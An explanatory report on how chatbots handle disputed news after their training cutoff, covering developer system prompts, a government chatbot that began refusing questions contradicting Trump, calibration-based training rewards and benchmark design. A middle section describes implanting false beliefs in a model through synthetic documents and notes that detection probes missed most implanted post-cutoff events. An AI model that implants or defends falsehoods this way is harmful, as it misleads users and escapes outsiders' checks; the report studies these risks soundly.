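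Developers also choose which events to include. The only news event with a full notice in the Opus 5 prompt concerns Anthropic's own products. This is reasonable, because people often ask a chatbot about itself and a false denial would look like a cover-up. But users' need for the information can't be the only criterion. The two court rulings on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic came in August and September 2026, also after the Opus 5 cutoff, and the company added no notice about them in October or November.

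Coverage also varies by model. The November 9 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has no export-control notice, although that model's knowledge ends in January. A user without search could therefore get a confirmation from Opus 5 and "I can't confirm or deny that" from Opus 4.7. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no notice either. The suspension happened before that model's stated cutoff, but only by a few weeks.

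### What OpenAI, xAI and Google have published

Other developers' public rules say less about events after the cutoff. The texts described here date from 2025, and the companies revise them often.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order fits the previous section's assumption that a wrong denial does more harm than a needless hedge. The document also included instructions to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and to take an objective point of view by default. This guidance is weak for disputed news because a model with an outdated verdict often isn't uncertain, as Elbadry and colleagues found for officeholders.

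xAI, the developer of Grok, put its system prompts online in May 2025. In a prompt for Grok 3, it described the model's knowledge as continuously updated, with no strict cutoff. That can be true of a system that searches, but the model's memory still has a cutoff, so the description could make Grok too confident whenever it doesn't search. A later prompt for Grok 4 asked the model to find sources representing all parties when analyzing current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. Looking for several sides is sensible. A blanket assumption of bias is less helpful because it doesn't distinguish a newspaper that has corrected its story from one that hasn't.

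Google's guidelines for the Gemini app focused on factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. An outdated answer about a bribery case usually wouldn't be that kind of error. Google also wanted Gemini to present several viewpoints on contested political topics, which is good advice while a dispute is unresolved but could produce false balance after a guilty plea.

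### People the prompts do not reach

Anthropic's published prompts apply to its web and mobile apps, and Anthropic notes that updates to them do not apply to the API. In May 2025, Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, and the answer included only the names Claude and Anthropic, whereas the app's prompt would have supplied the full model name. Likewise, when a news site uses Claude through the API, Claude receives no export-control notice or date unless the site's programmers add them.

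This affects tests such as Full Fact's, which also used APIs. OpenAI's objection to that method is fair for consumer apps, but many people use these models in other companies' products, where the model developer's prompt may be absent.

Even in Anthropic's apps, users may not learn that an instruction shaped an answer. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) tells the model not to attribute its behavior to its system prompt, on the grounds that users can't see the prompt and would find this confusing. That is reasonable for a rule about bullet points, but a user asking about a disputed claim would want to know that the developer supplied the fact, particularly if the developer is a party to the dispute. The export-control notice partly solves this by giving Claude a public statement to link to.

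### The America.gov chatbot

A developer can use the same kind of control to remove a correct verdict. On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot for questions about the federal government. According to Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026), the chatbot based its answers on official sources, and Joe Gebbia, who led the project, said the team had built it with help from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

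CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale tested the chatbot on the day of the launch and again the next day. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) gives an account of Dale's findings:

| Question | September 29 | September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2020 election? | Joe Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232, with no sign of widespread fraud | Said it couldn't answer |
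| Did Trump inherit the worst inflation in history? | No; it was 3% when Trump took office in January 2025 | Said it couldn't answer |

Dale reported the same change on many other topics, but The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot still debunked some of Trump's other claims.

The reports infer that the administration deliberately stopped the chatbot from contradicting Trump, but they differ in how firmly they state this. Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, while the subheading of Legum's article states that someone "censored" it. The White House told reporters only that the site would "continue to be updated" with more features and the most accurate federal information. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) dates that reply to September 29, before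 Dale reported the refusals, but the reply is too general to count as an announcement of them.

A deliberate change is still the most likely explanation. Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, but chance is very unlikely to have turned answers on so many subjects into refusals at once. The purpose is less certain. The team might have wanted to limit a government service to practical questions, but the site still answered questions about some of Trump's claims, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The method is also unknown. Someone could have edited the system prompt, added a filter to block certain questions, or changed the documents the chatbot could use.

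Whatever the method, the evidence about the 2020 election did not change overnight. By contrast, when Meta blocked questions about the Trump shooting in 2024, reports were still confused. PolitiFact gave a date and a reason when it withdrew its laboratory verdict, but a user who first tried America.gov on September 30 could not have known that it had answered the question a day earlier.

In an earlier case, in February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed it, blamed an employee and removed the line. Outsiders could identify the cause of Grok's behavior because they could see the prompt. Anthropic's dated prompts make such edits easier to find because anyone can compare two versions, but this works only for the text that Anthropic publishes.

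## Training models to give calibrated and dated verdicts

A system prompt can instruct a model to acknowledge the limits of its information, but the instruction often conflicts with behavior learned in training. Changing what training rewards takes longer, but it also affects the answers people get through an API.

### Why graders favor a guess

After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further by rewarding good answers, and compares versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Many graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so the model does better by guessing, however unsure it is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks and found that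 nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements.

Search doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing conclusive. For disputed news, "unproven" can be the correct verdict, but a grader whose answer key contains only "true" and "false" never rewards it. If the key labels unproven claims "false", as some fact-checking datasets do, training rewards the model for calling an unproven accusation false.

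Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs one point at a threshold of 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. (The paper gives two points for 0.75, apparently a slip.) A threshold of 0.9 treats a wrong verdict as nine times as bad as a needless hedge, close to the ten-to-one ratio in the earlier example of when to call a claim false.

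The proposal is an argument about incentives, and the paper includes no model trained with the new scoring. The proposal also allows a model only to answer or decline. A model that states its confidence gives the user more information, but the grader then needs a way to score that confidence.

### Scoring stated confidence

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

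Let p be the chance that a model's answer is right and q the confidence it states. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its confidence honestly. A model that is right 85% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, if it states 0.85. The expected penalty rises to 0.15 if it states 1.0 and to 0.19 if it states 0.6, so the rule discourages both overconfidence and needless doubt.

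Used alone in training, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence and receive a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. For an honest model the average reward works out at p − p(1 − p), which is p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance. A model that always claims certainty gets 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, or 2p − 1 on average.

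| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | Combined reward, honest confidence | Combined reward, confidence of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| 85% | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.700 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.040 | −0.600 |

False certainty barely lowers the model's score when the model is nearly always right, but lowers it a lot when the model is guessing. Under the right-or-wrong reward, false certainty doesn't lower the score in any row.

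Damani and colleagues proved that a reward of this type can be built from any proper rule whose penalties are bounded. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model would do better to write nonsense with zero confidence, which gets a reward of 0.

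They tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, much as a search might miss the report of the mayor's plea. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

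| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, calibration was worse with the ordinary reward than without extra training. The combined reward did much better, but its error of 0.21 is still large. A developer therefore can't assume that calibration learned on trivia or mathematics carries over to bribery allegations.

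The experiment also gives some evidence that training improves calibration more than prompting does. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to analyze its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

None of this deals with stale verdicts by itself, because the reward depends on an answer key that can go out of date. A key written in April would still mark "The allegation is unproven" as right in December, even if the allegation had since been proven. To teach a model how often verdicts change, the developer has to score it against later outcomes.

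### Training on stories that later resolved

A developer can build such a key from old stories. For each one, the developer picks a past date, gathers only what sources had published by then, asks the model for a probability and scores it against what happened next. For the mayor, the developer would give the model the March article and the denial, and might ask how likely the mayor was to plead guilty or be convicted by the end of the year. After the September plea, a forecast of 0.4 would get a Brier penalty of 0.36 and a forecast of 0.05 about 0.90. Over thousands of stories, the model would learn how often accusations like this one prove true.

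*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training on forecasting questions. The researchers took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a random date before betting was due to close, showed a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date, and used the negative Brier score as the reward. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because by a second pass it had in effect already learned how events turned out.

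They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the betting market. It also made the model better calibrated than o1, which was probably ten to a hundred times larger.

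Training with a proper scoring rule can still produce too many extreme forecasts. The usual training algorithm samples several answers to each question and divides their rewards by how widely the rewards vary, which shrinks the penalty for a badly wrong forecast. With that algorithm, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. Developers training a model on disputed claims would need to watch for the same drift toward certainty.

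Turtel and colleagues chose the headlines themselves, so their model got no practice in looking for evidence, as *FutureWorld* (2026) points out. The same criticism applies to a project by Jeen and colleagues that *FutureWorld* describes, in which a 120-billion-parameter model improved at forecasting after training on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model in *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026) searches for evidence itself but can use only what was available before a cutoff date. Every cutoff comes after the period in which the base model was released, so the model can't remember the answers.

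That project also filters for open disputes. It keeps a question only if people had bet at least $5,000 on it and the market price at the cutoff was between 10% and 90%, so bettors had not settled the matter. A developer could use a similar filter to leave out claims that only look controversial.

### How close AI forecasters are to professionals

AI systems now forecast well enough to make this approach plausible. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round of a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters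 on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, on a separate benchmark.

Wilson also ranked people and bots individually, and professionals took the first four places. Choosing good bots matters a lot too, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

The contest results don't show how much of the improvement came from training on resolved questions. The contest also used questions that could be scored. A question like "Did the mayor take the money?" has no deadline and no agreed rule for deciding the answer, so it is harder to train on.

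### When the later outcome is a poor label

The outcome of a story can differ from the truth. If the mayor took the money but prosecutors dropped the case because a witness died, the record would show no conviction. A model trained on such records learns to predict convictions. Suppose half of all accusations of some kind are true, and courts confirm 60% of the true ones and none of the false ones. A model that learned this perfectly would give each accusation a 30% chance of being confirmed. If it then told users that the accusation was probably false, it would be unfair to the accusers, half of whom were right.

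Under a proper scoring rule, random mistakes in the labels instead teach the model to hedge needlessly on settled claims. If 10% of labels are wrong in either direction, a claim with a 95% chance of being true gets the label "true" 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), so the model would learn to say 86%. The label can also change after training. Training on PolitiFact's verdict in December 2020 would have rewarded a confident "false" on the claim that the virus was engineered, but six months later PolitiFact considered the claim "in dispute".

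Claims that stay disputed have no outcome to train on, and leaving them out biases the training data. Turtel and colleagues ran into a related problem with questions such as "Will X happen before a certain date?" These can resolve to "yes" at any time but to "no" only at the deadline, so a collection of resolved questions contains too many yeses. The researchers therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. A collection of resolved scandals would have the same bias, because a guilty plea settles an accusation at once, while an unfounded accusation may fade from the news without being resolved. A model trained on it would overestimate how likely accusations are to be true.

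A better question is whether the claim will be confirmed, debunked, withdrawn or still disputed on a fixed date. The developer can then score "still disputed" like any other outcome. The simplest version is whether the claim's status will change within a year. Training on that question would teach a model to estimate the chance of a change, which is an input to the staleness formula. No published study appears to have tried it.

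Slow disputes are still a problem. The questions in *Do Your Own Research* resolved within 90 days of the cutoff, whereas the bribery and laboratory-leak stories took much longer. A developer would have to use old disputes to get enough slow ones, but a recent model has already been trained on many of their outcomes.

### Teaching a model to ignore what came later

A model told to answer as if it didn't know about later events often reveals them anyway. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, call this failure "temporal leakage". For example, a model told to describe Twitter as of May 2015 may mention that Elon Musk bought it. In May 2026 they published a training method, temporal critique fine-tuning, that reduces such leaks.

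The method trains a model to judge answers. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, received a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer. It wrote a short critique of anything in the answer that nobody could have known at the cutoff, and ended with a verdict of "right" or "wrong". The researchers then trained two Qwen 2.5 models to produce the same critiques. In one example, a model had listed facts about the 2020 Olympics as of January 1, 2020, including that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020". GPT-5.4 objected that on January 1 one could say only that the relay was due to begin then. (It missed a second error, since the organizers called off that start when they postponed the Games.)

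The researchers gave the trained models two tests, which the models answered without writing critiques. One test asked for the date of an event, such as the rescue of twelve boys from a flooded cave in Thailand, with a cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before the event. Giving the correct date counted as a leak. The other test asked for a list of facts about a topic as of a past date.

| Model and method | Event dates leaked | Listed facts leaked | Listed facts accurate |
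|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction only | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on model answers | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on critiques | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction only | 69.80% | 23.34% | 69.49% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on model answers | 20.75% | 16.32% | 71.01% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on critiques | 5.80% | 11.76% | 73.81% |

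Much larger commercial models also leaked event dates when given only instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 20.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 22.25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%.

The paper's headline reductions of 41.89 and 37.79 percentage points average the two tests, but the event-date test overstates the method's benefit because models could avoid all leakage by always answering "I don't know". The fact lists are a fairer test because they also measure accuracy, and they showed a moderate improvement. Attention to dates seems to have caused the improvement. When Ding and colleagues replaced the critiques for the fact lists with ones that checked only whether each fact was true, the smaller model's leakage went back up to 22.01%.

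Careful prompting achieves part of this without training. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their assigned cutoff and briefly recall relevant facts with their years before answering. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on 900 historical events from 72.0% to 89.5%.

Ignoring later knowledge is a different skill from recognizing that one's own knowledge is old. These tests require a model to leave out later events it knows about, whereas a model with a stale verdict has to allow for later events it doesn't know about. The two aims can conflict. The benchmark that Asai and colleagues built asks whether a named event has ever occurred, and the correct answer is "No" if the event happened in or after the assigned cutoff year. That answer is right in a historical exercise, but ChatGPT was wrong when it gave the same kind of answer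 about the Maduro raid, saying "That didn't happen."

Sorting facts by date is still useful for disputed news, mainly for preparing training data. If a model has already learned how a scandal ended, training it on that scandal rewards recall and makes it overconfident about cases that are still open. Dated verdicts also depend on this skill, since a verdict labeled "As of June 2025" is inaccurate if it draws on events from August.

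Nobody seems to have trained a model specifically to date its verdicts, but the critique method looks adaptable to this. A developer could keep the knowledge cutoff fixed and vary the current date. The critic would accept a plain "The allegation is unproven" one day after the cutoff but reject it a year later, when the answer should include a date. It would always reject "as of my last update" in an answer about Barack Obama's birthplace, because that question is settled.

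### Updating the model itself

Another approach is to put the newer facts into the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, most simply by continuing to train the model on recent articles. Evidence on this is limited, but Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new information at first reduced the rate of made-up statements and later increased it. Older articles would also outnumber the new ones.

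Developers can shift that balance by generating many more documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started from a detailed description of a world in which some claim was true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised varied documents matching it, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

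They did this for 24 claims, all false, so that they could tell an implanted fact from one the model already knew. The claims ranged from invented news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, to the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The plausible ones held up well:

- The model used them in practical tasks. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it was asked to write software for a smart oven and applied the false temperature.
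- It kept them under pressure. Telling the model that its recent training had included something false made little difference, and it usually held its position through four rounds of argument with another model.
- More time to think did not help. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, stuck to its implanted facts however long it reasoned.
- Probes that detect whether a model represents a statement as true mostly classified the implanted facts as true.

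The absurd claims were more fragile. The model used the false law of gravity in physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Facts supplied only through a system prompt also influenced the model's behavior, but the model often stopped asserting them when challenged.

The method should work best on news about unseen events, because nothing in the model's training text contradicts them. It also worked on invented events dated before the cutoff, which contradicted the training text, so it could probably replace an old verdict on a reopened claim. But the trained model did not always state the facts it had learned. When asked open questions about events after its cutoff, it declined to answer 20% of the time, saying the event was too recent, compared with half the time for the original model. A developer who adds new facts would also have to update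 the cutoff date the model has learned for itself.

The method is effective because it implants beliefs firmly, but this is a drawback for disputes that may change again. If a developer implants "the accusation is false" and a court later confirms the accusation, the model may argue with users who tell it the news. Writing the documents around dated events, such as "the inquiry cleared the mayor in May", would be safer. The method is also hard to scale, since at 40,000 documents per claim, a thousand disputed stories would take 40 million documents.

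### The objection that the method can implant falsehoods

*Believe It or Not* demonstrates that a method for correcting outdated verdicts can also implant false ones. A developer, or a government with power over a developer, could teach a model that an inquiry had cleared a guilty official. Users of America.gov could at least see that the chatbot had begun refusing questions, but a model with an implanted falsehood would answer fluently and defend its answer.

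Outsiders would have trouble detecting implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on a smaller model to separate them from true statements. The probe caught most of them but missed every invented event from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it, and these are the categories closest to disputed news. It also needed access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have.

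In defense of the method, developers already choose their models' training data, so they could slant a model's beliefs without synthetic documents. An honest developer could also publish each fact it adds, with a source and a date. That would help outsiders catch mistakes, such as treating the heading of the June 2026 intelligence release as an established finding about COVID-19. It would not expose a developer who adds a false claim and leaves it off the list.

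Search is a better remedy than training on synthetic documents for most disputed claims, because users can open the source and the model needs no retraining when a claim's status changes again. Synthetic documents make more sense for a small number of well-documented outcomes that a model keeps getting wrong even after searching.

### What researchers have tested on disputed news

No published study seems to have tested any of these methods on real disputed claims whose status changed after training.

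| Method | Tested on | Disputed news? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold with a penalty for wrong answers | Theoretical argument only | No |
| Reward for accuracy and honest confidence | Factual questions, mathematics and science | No |
| Training on resolved questions | Bets on future events | In part |
| Temporal critique | Dates of past events and encyclopedia-style facts | No |
| Synthetic documents | 24 false claims, including invented news | No real disputes |

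Training on resolved questions comes closest because its questions concerned real events that were uncertain at the time. Some may well have involved accusations or court cases, but Turtel and colleagues give one overall score for all 1,265 test questions, so we can't tell how well their model did on those. The model also produced a probability for a bet with fixed rules, while a user who asks about the mayor needs a sentence that says what is known and how recent it is. A model that forecasts well could still word that sentence badly.

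## Testing how a model handles stories that changed

Testing whether any of these training methods works on disputed news requires a set of real claims whose status changed after a model's cutoff. No public benchmark seems to offer one, but several recent tests cover parts of the problem, and their results and mistakes are a good guide to building such a set.

### Collecting claims with a dated history

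Each entry should list every status a claim has had, with a date and a source for each. The mayor's entry would list the claim as disputed in March and confirmed in September.

The date of a change should be the day the public could first have known of it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a paper on testing models' forecasts against past events, similarly prompts a language model for the earliest date when anyone could have publicly verified a claim. For a court ruling, that is the day the court released it. By this rule, the status of the mayor's claim changed on the day of the plea, even if fact-checkers wrote about it a month later.

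The tester then compares each claim's status at a model's cutoff with its status on the day of the test:

| Group | At the cutoff | On the test day | Good answer without search | Good answer with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed since | Disputed or judged false | True | Dated verdict | True, naming the event that settled it |
| Debunked since | Disputed or judged true | False | Dated verdict | False, naming the finding |
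| Still open | Disputed | Disputed | Dated verdict | Unproven as of today |
| Unchanged | Settled | Settled the same way | Firm verdict | Firm verdict |

A claim's group depends on the model's cutoff, so the mayor's case is "confirmed since" for a model trained up to April and "unchanged" for one trained up to the following summer. Claims that changed in the last few months before an announced cutoff are hard to place, so it is safer to report them separately. Sun and colleagues kept only recent claims that were new to every model they tested. That makes scores easy to compare, but including one very recent model can rule out most of the changed claims.

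None of these groups covers claims that went from settled to disputed, like the one on which PolitiFact withdrew its verdict. There are probably too few such claims to fill a group of 50, but a tester should still include them because they are the hardest cases for a model, and report the answers one by one.

Archives of fact-checks are a poor source of confirmed claims. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 8% of 115,952 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organizations were "true", and the share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. A model that denied every claim would do very well on a random sample from such an archive. Confirmed claims will have to come mostly from guilty pleas, official inquiries and newspapers' corrections. Taking only one claim from each story also helps, because fifty claims about one scandal would mostly test whether the model knew about that scandal.

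Two people should independently label each claim's status at each date, which makes 800 judgements for 200 claims with two dates each. For each date, they should use only sources that existed by then, because someone who knows about the plea will probably find the March report more convincing than it was. A third person can resolve disagreements, but if two careful readers of the same evidence disagree on whether a claim was settled, it was probably still open.

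*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims that comes close to this standard. Three people verified each claim from scratch, and every label carries a reference date. But each claim has only one date, so the benchmark can't show what the right verdict was before or after that date.

### Asking the questions

The tester should put each claim to the model both with and without search. The runs without search show whether the model allows for the age of its information, and the runs with search show whether it looks for newer evidence and uses it well.

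Each claim also needs at least three wordings. For the claim about the mayor, the neutral wording is "Did the mayor take money from the contractor?" One leading version assumes guilt ("How long had the mayor been taking the contractor's money?") and another assumes innocence ("Why did the newspaper invent the story about the mayor?"). A leading question must not reveal the outcome the model is being tested on, as "When did the mayor plead guilty?" would.

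Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the tester should ask each question several times. With 200 claims, two search settings, three wordings and five attempts, each model must give 6,000 answers. Search results vary too, so the tester should run the search half of the test on all models within a few days. The tester should also report whether the answers came from the consumer app or an API, since companies have disputed results on that ground.

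### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what matters:

- The **stale-verdict rate** is the share of changed claims on which the model presents its old verdict as current. A dated verdict doesn't count as stale.
- The **needless-hedge rate** is the share of settled claims on which the model hedges. Without search, only the unchanged group counts. With search, hedging on a changed claim is also needless if the new evidence settles it.
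- The **Brier score**, which the previous section used as a training reward, here compares the stated probability that a claim is true with the outcome, averaged over all claims. Lower is better.
- The **calibration error** is again an average gap across groups of answers, here between the stated probability and the share of claims that were true, with larger groups counting for more.

The last two measures require the model to state a probability, which takes a separate prompt if its ordinary answers don't include one. Neither measure covers open claims, because those have no outcome yet.

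Suppose, in an invented example, that a test has 200 claims, 50 in each group. At the cutoff, all 50 claims confirmed since looked false and all 50 debunked since looked true. Half of the unchanged claims are true. Three models take the test:

- One always gives its old verdict. It states 95% confidence in each firm verdict and calls the open claims unproven.
- Another hedges on everything, giving each claim a 50% chance of being true.
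- A third can search and usually discriminates. It finds the current verdict for 80 of the 100 changed claims and gives the old one for the other 20, split evenly between the two groups. It hedges on six unchanged claims, three of them true, and gives firm verdicts on five open ones. It states 90% confidence in its firm verdicts and a 50% chance when it hedges.

| Measure | Old verdict | Always hedges | Discriminates |
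|---|---|---|---|
| Stale verdicts on changed claims | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Current verdicts on changed claims | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Needless hedges on unchanged claims | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Firm verdicts on open claims | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Calibration error | 0.62 | 0 | 0.04 |

The model that always hedges has the best stale-verdict rate. Its calibration error is zero because it gives every claim a 50% chance of being true, and 75 of the 150 claims with an outcome are true, but a user learns nothing from that about any particular claim. The model that always repeats its old verdict has the best needless-hedge rate. By reporting only one of these figures, a developer could make either model look better than the one that distinguishes between claims.

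The Brier score ranks the three models sensibly here only because the test has so many changed claims. If only five of the 150 claims had changed and each model kept the same error rates, the old-verdict model would score 0.033 and the discriminating model a worse 0.043, mainly because of its needless hedges. Yet if a stale verdict does ten times as much harm as a needless hedge, the old-verdict model's five stale verdicts do as much harm as 50 needless hedges, while the discriminating model's one stale verdict and roughly 17 needless hedges do as much as about 27. Publishing the rates for each group separately avoids this problem by letting readers apply their own estimates of how often claims change and how much each error matters.

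A test of this size can tell these three models apart, but not two good models. A stale-verdict rate of 20% on 100 claims has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a needless-hedge rate of 12% on 50 claims has a margin of about 9 points.

A model can also reach the right verdict by luck. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models without search on questions about laws that legislators amended after the models' training cutoffs. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so guessing would have got about half of them right. The models seldom declined to answer and mostly applied the old law with confidence. A test on disputed news should therefore check whether the answer names the event that changed the claim's status. For example,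 when a mayor accused of taking money has since pleaded guilty, a model that says the mayor took it should get less credit if it doesn't mention the plea.

### What tests split by cutoff have found

Two studies from June 2025 compared how models judged claims from before and after their training cutoffs, and got opposite results. Both tested models that are now old.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025. It scored them by macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives true and false claims equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common label. All seven models did worse on the newer claims. GPT-4o fell from 70.07 to 48.74, no better than guessing, and it answered "Unknown" to 29.00% of the newer claims, up from 7.53% of the older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the least, falling from 72.91 to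 64.36. Every model was tested on the same two periods, so some of the differences between models probably come from how recent their training data was.

Yang and colleagues also tested search, which raised GPT-4o's overall score from 64.50 to 83.83. To save money, they let the models search only for claims the models had first got wrong. GPT-4o corrected 52.56% of those. The reported improvement is probably too large, because a model with search might also have read a bad page and changed some of its right answers.

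*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.57% on claims from before its training cutoff and 80.45% on later ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 66.05% and 79.75%.

A model can't know more about events after its training than about events before it, so something else must explain the increase. Saju and colleagues point out that a claim published after the cutoff can concern an earlier event. They also suggest that OpenAI may have tuned its models on newer data, and that models may judge claims partly by their wording. The mix of labels could also contribute. If "true" verdicts became rarer over the years in this collection too, a model that leans toward "false" would do better on recent claims without knowing anything about them.

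The accuracy figures also exclude claims on which a model reached no verdict. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the five models, 73.31%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. It therefore classified about 42% of all claims correctly, compared with about 58% for GPT-3.5. Which model did better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with no verdict.

Other results are just as mixed. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found no abrupt drop after the cutoff and another that found a drop only for true claims. It also cites a decline found with *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark that adds claims from professional fact-checkers every quarter and has released about 24,000 so far.

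These studies test how models handle unseen events, not whether they repeat stale verdicts, because a claim that first appeared after the cutoff has no old verdict to repeat. The mayor's case would count as an old claim, and a benchmark that stored only the first fact-check would mark the stale answer as correct.

### The closest public benchmarks

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the public benchmark that comes closest to testing a change of status. It covers 737 news events from November 2025, with 4,392 claims that a language model wrote and people checked. Each event has three sets of evidence, gathered from what was available three days before the headline, on the day, and three days after. The right label for a claim depends on which set the model sees. The number of claims labelled "ambiguous" falls from 3,698 with the earliest evidence to 1,489 with the latest.

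| Model | Accuracy, earliest evidence | Macro F1, earliest evidence | Accuracy, latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 30.5 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 64.2 | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 60.3 | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 53.7 | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 33.5 | 69.4% |

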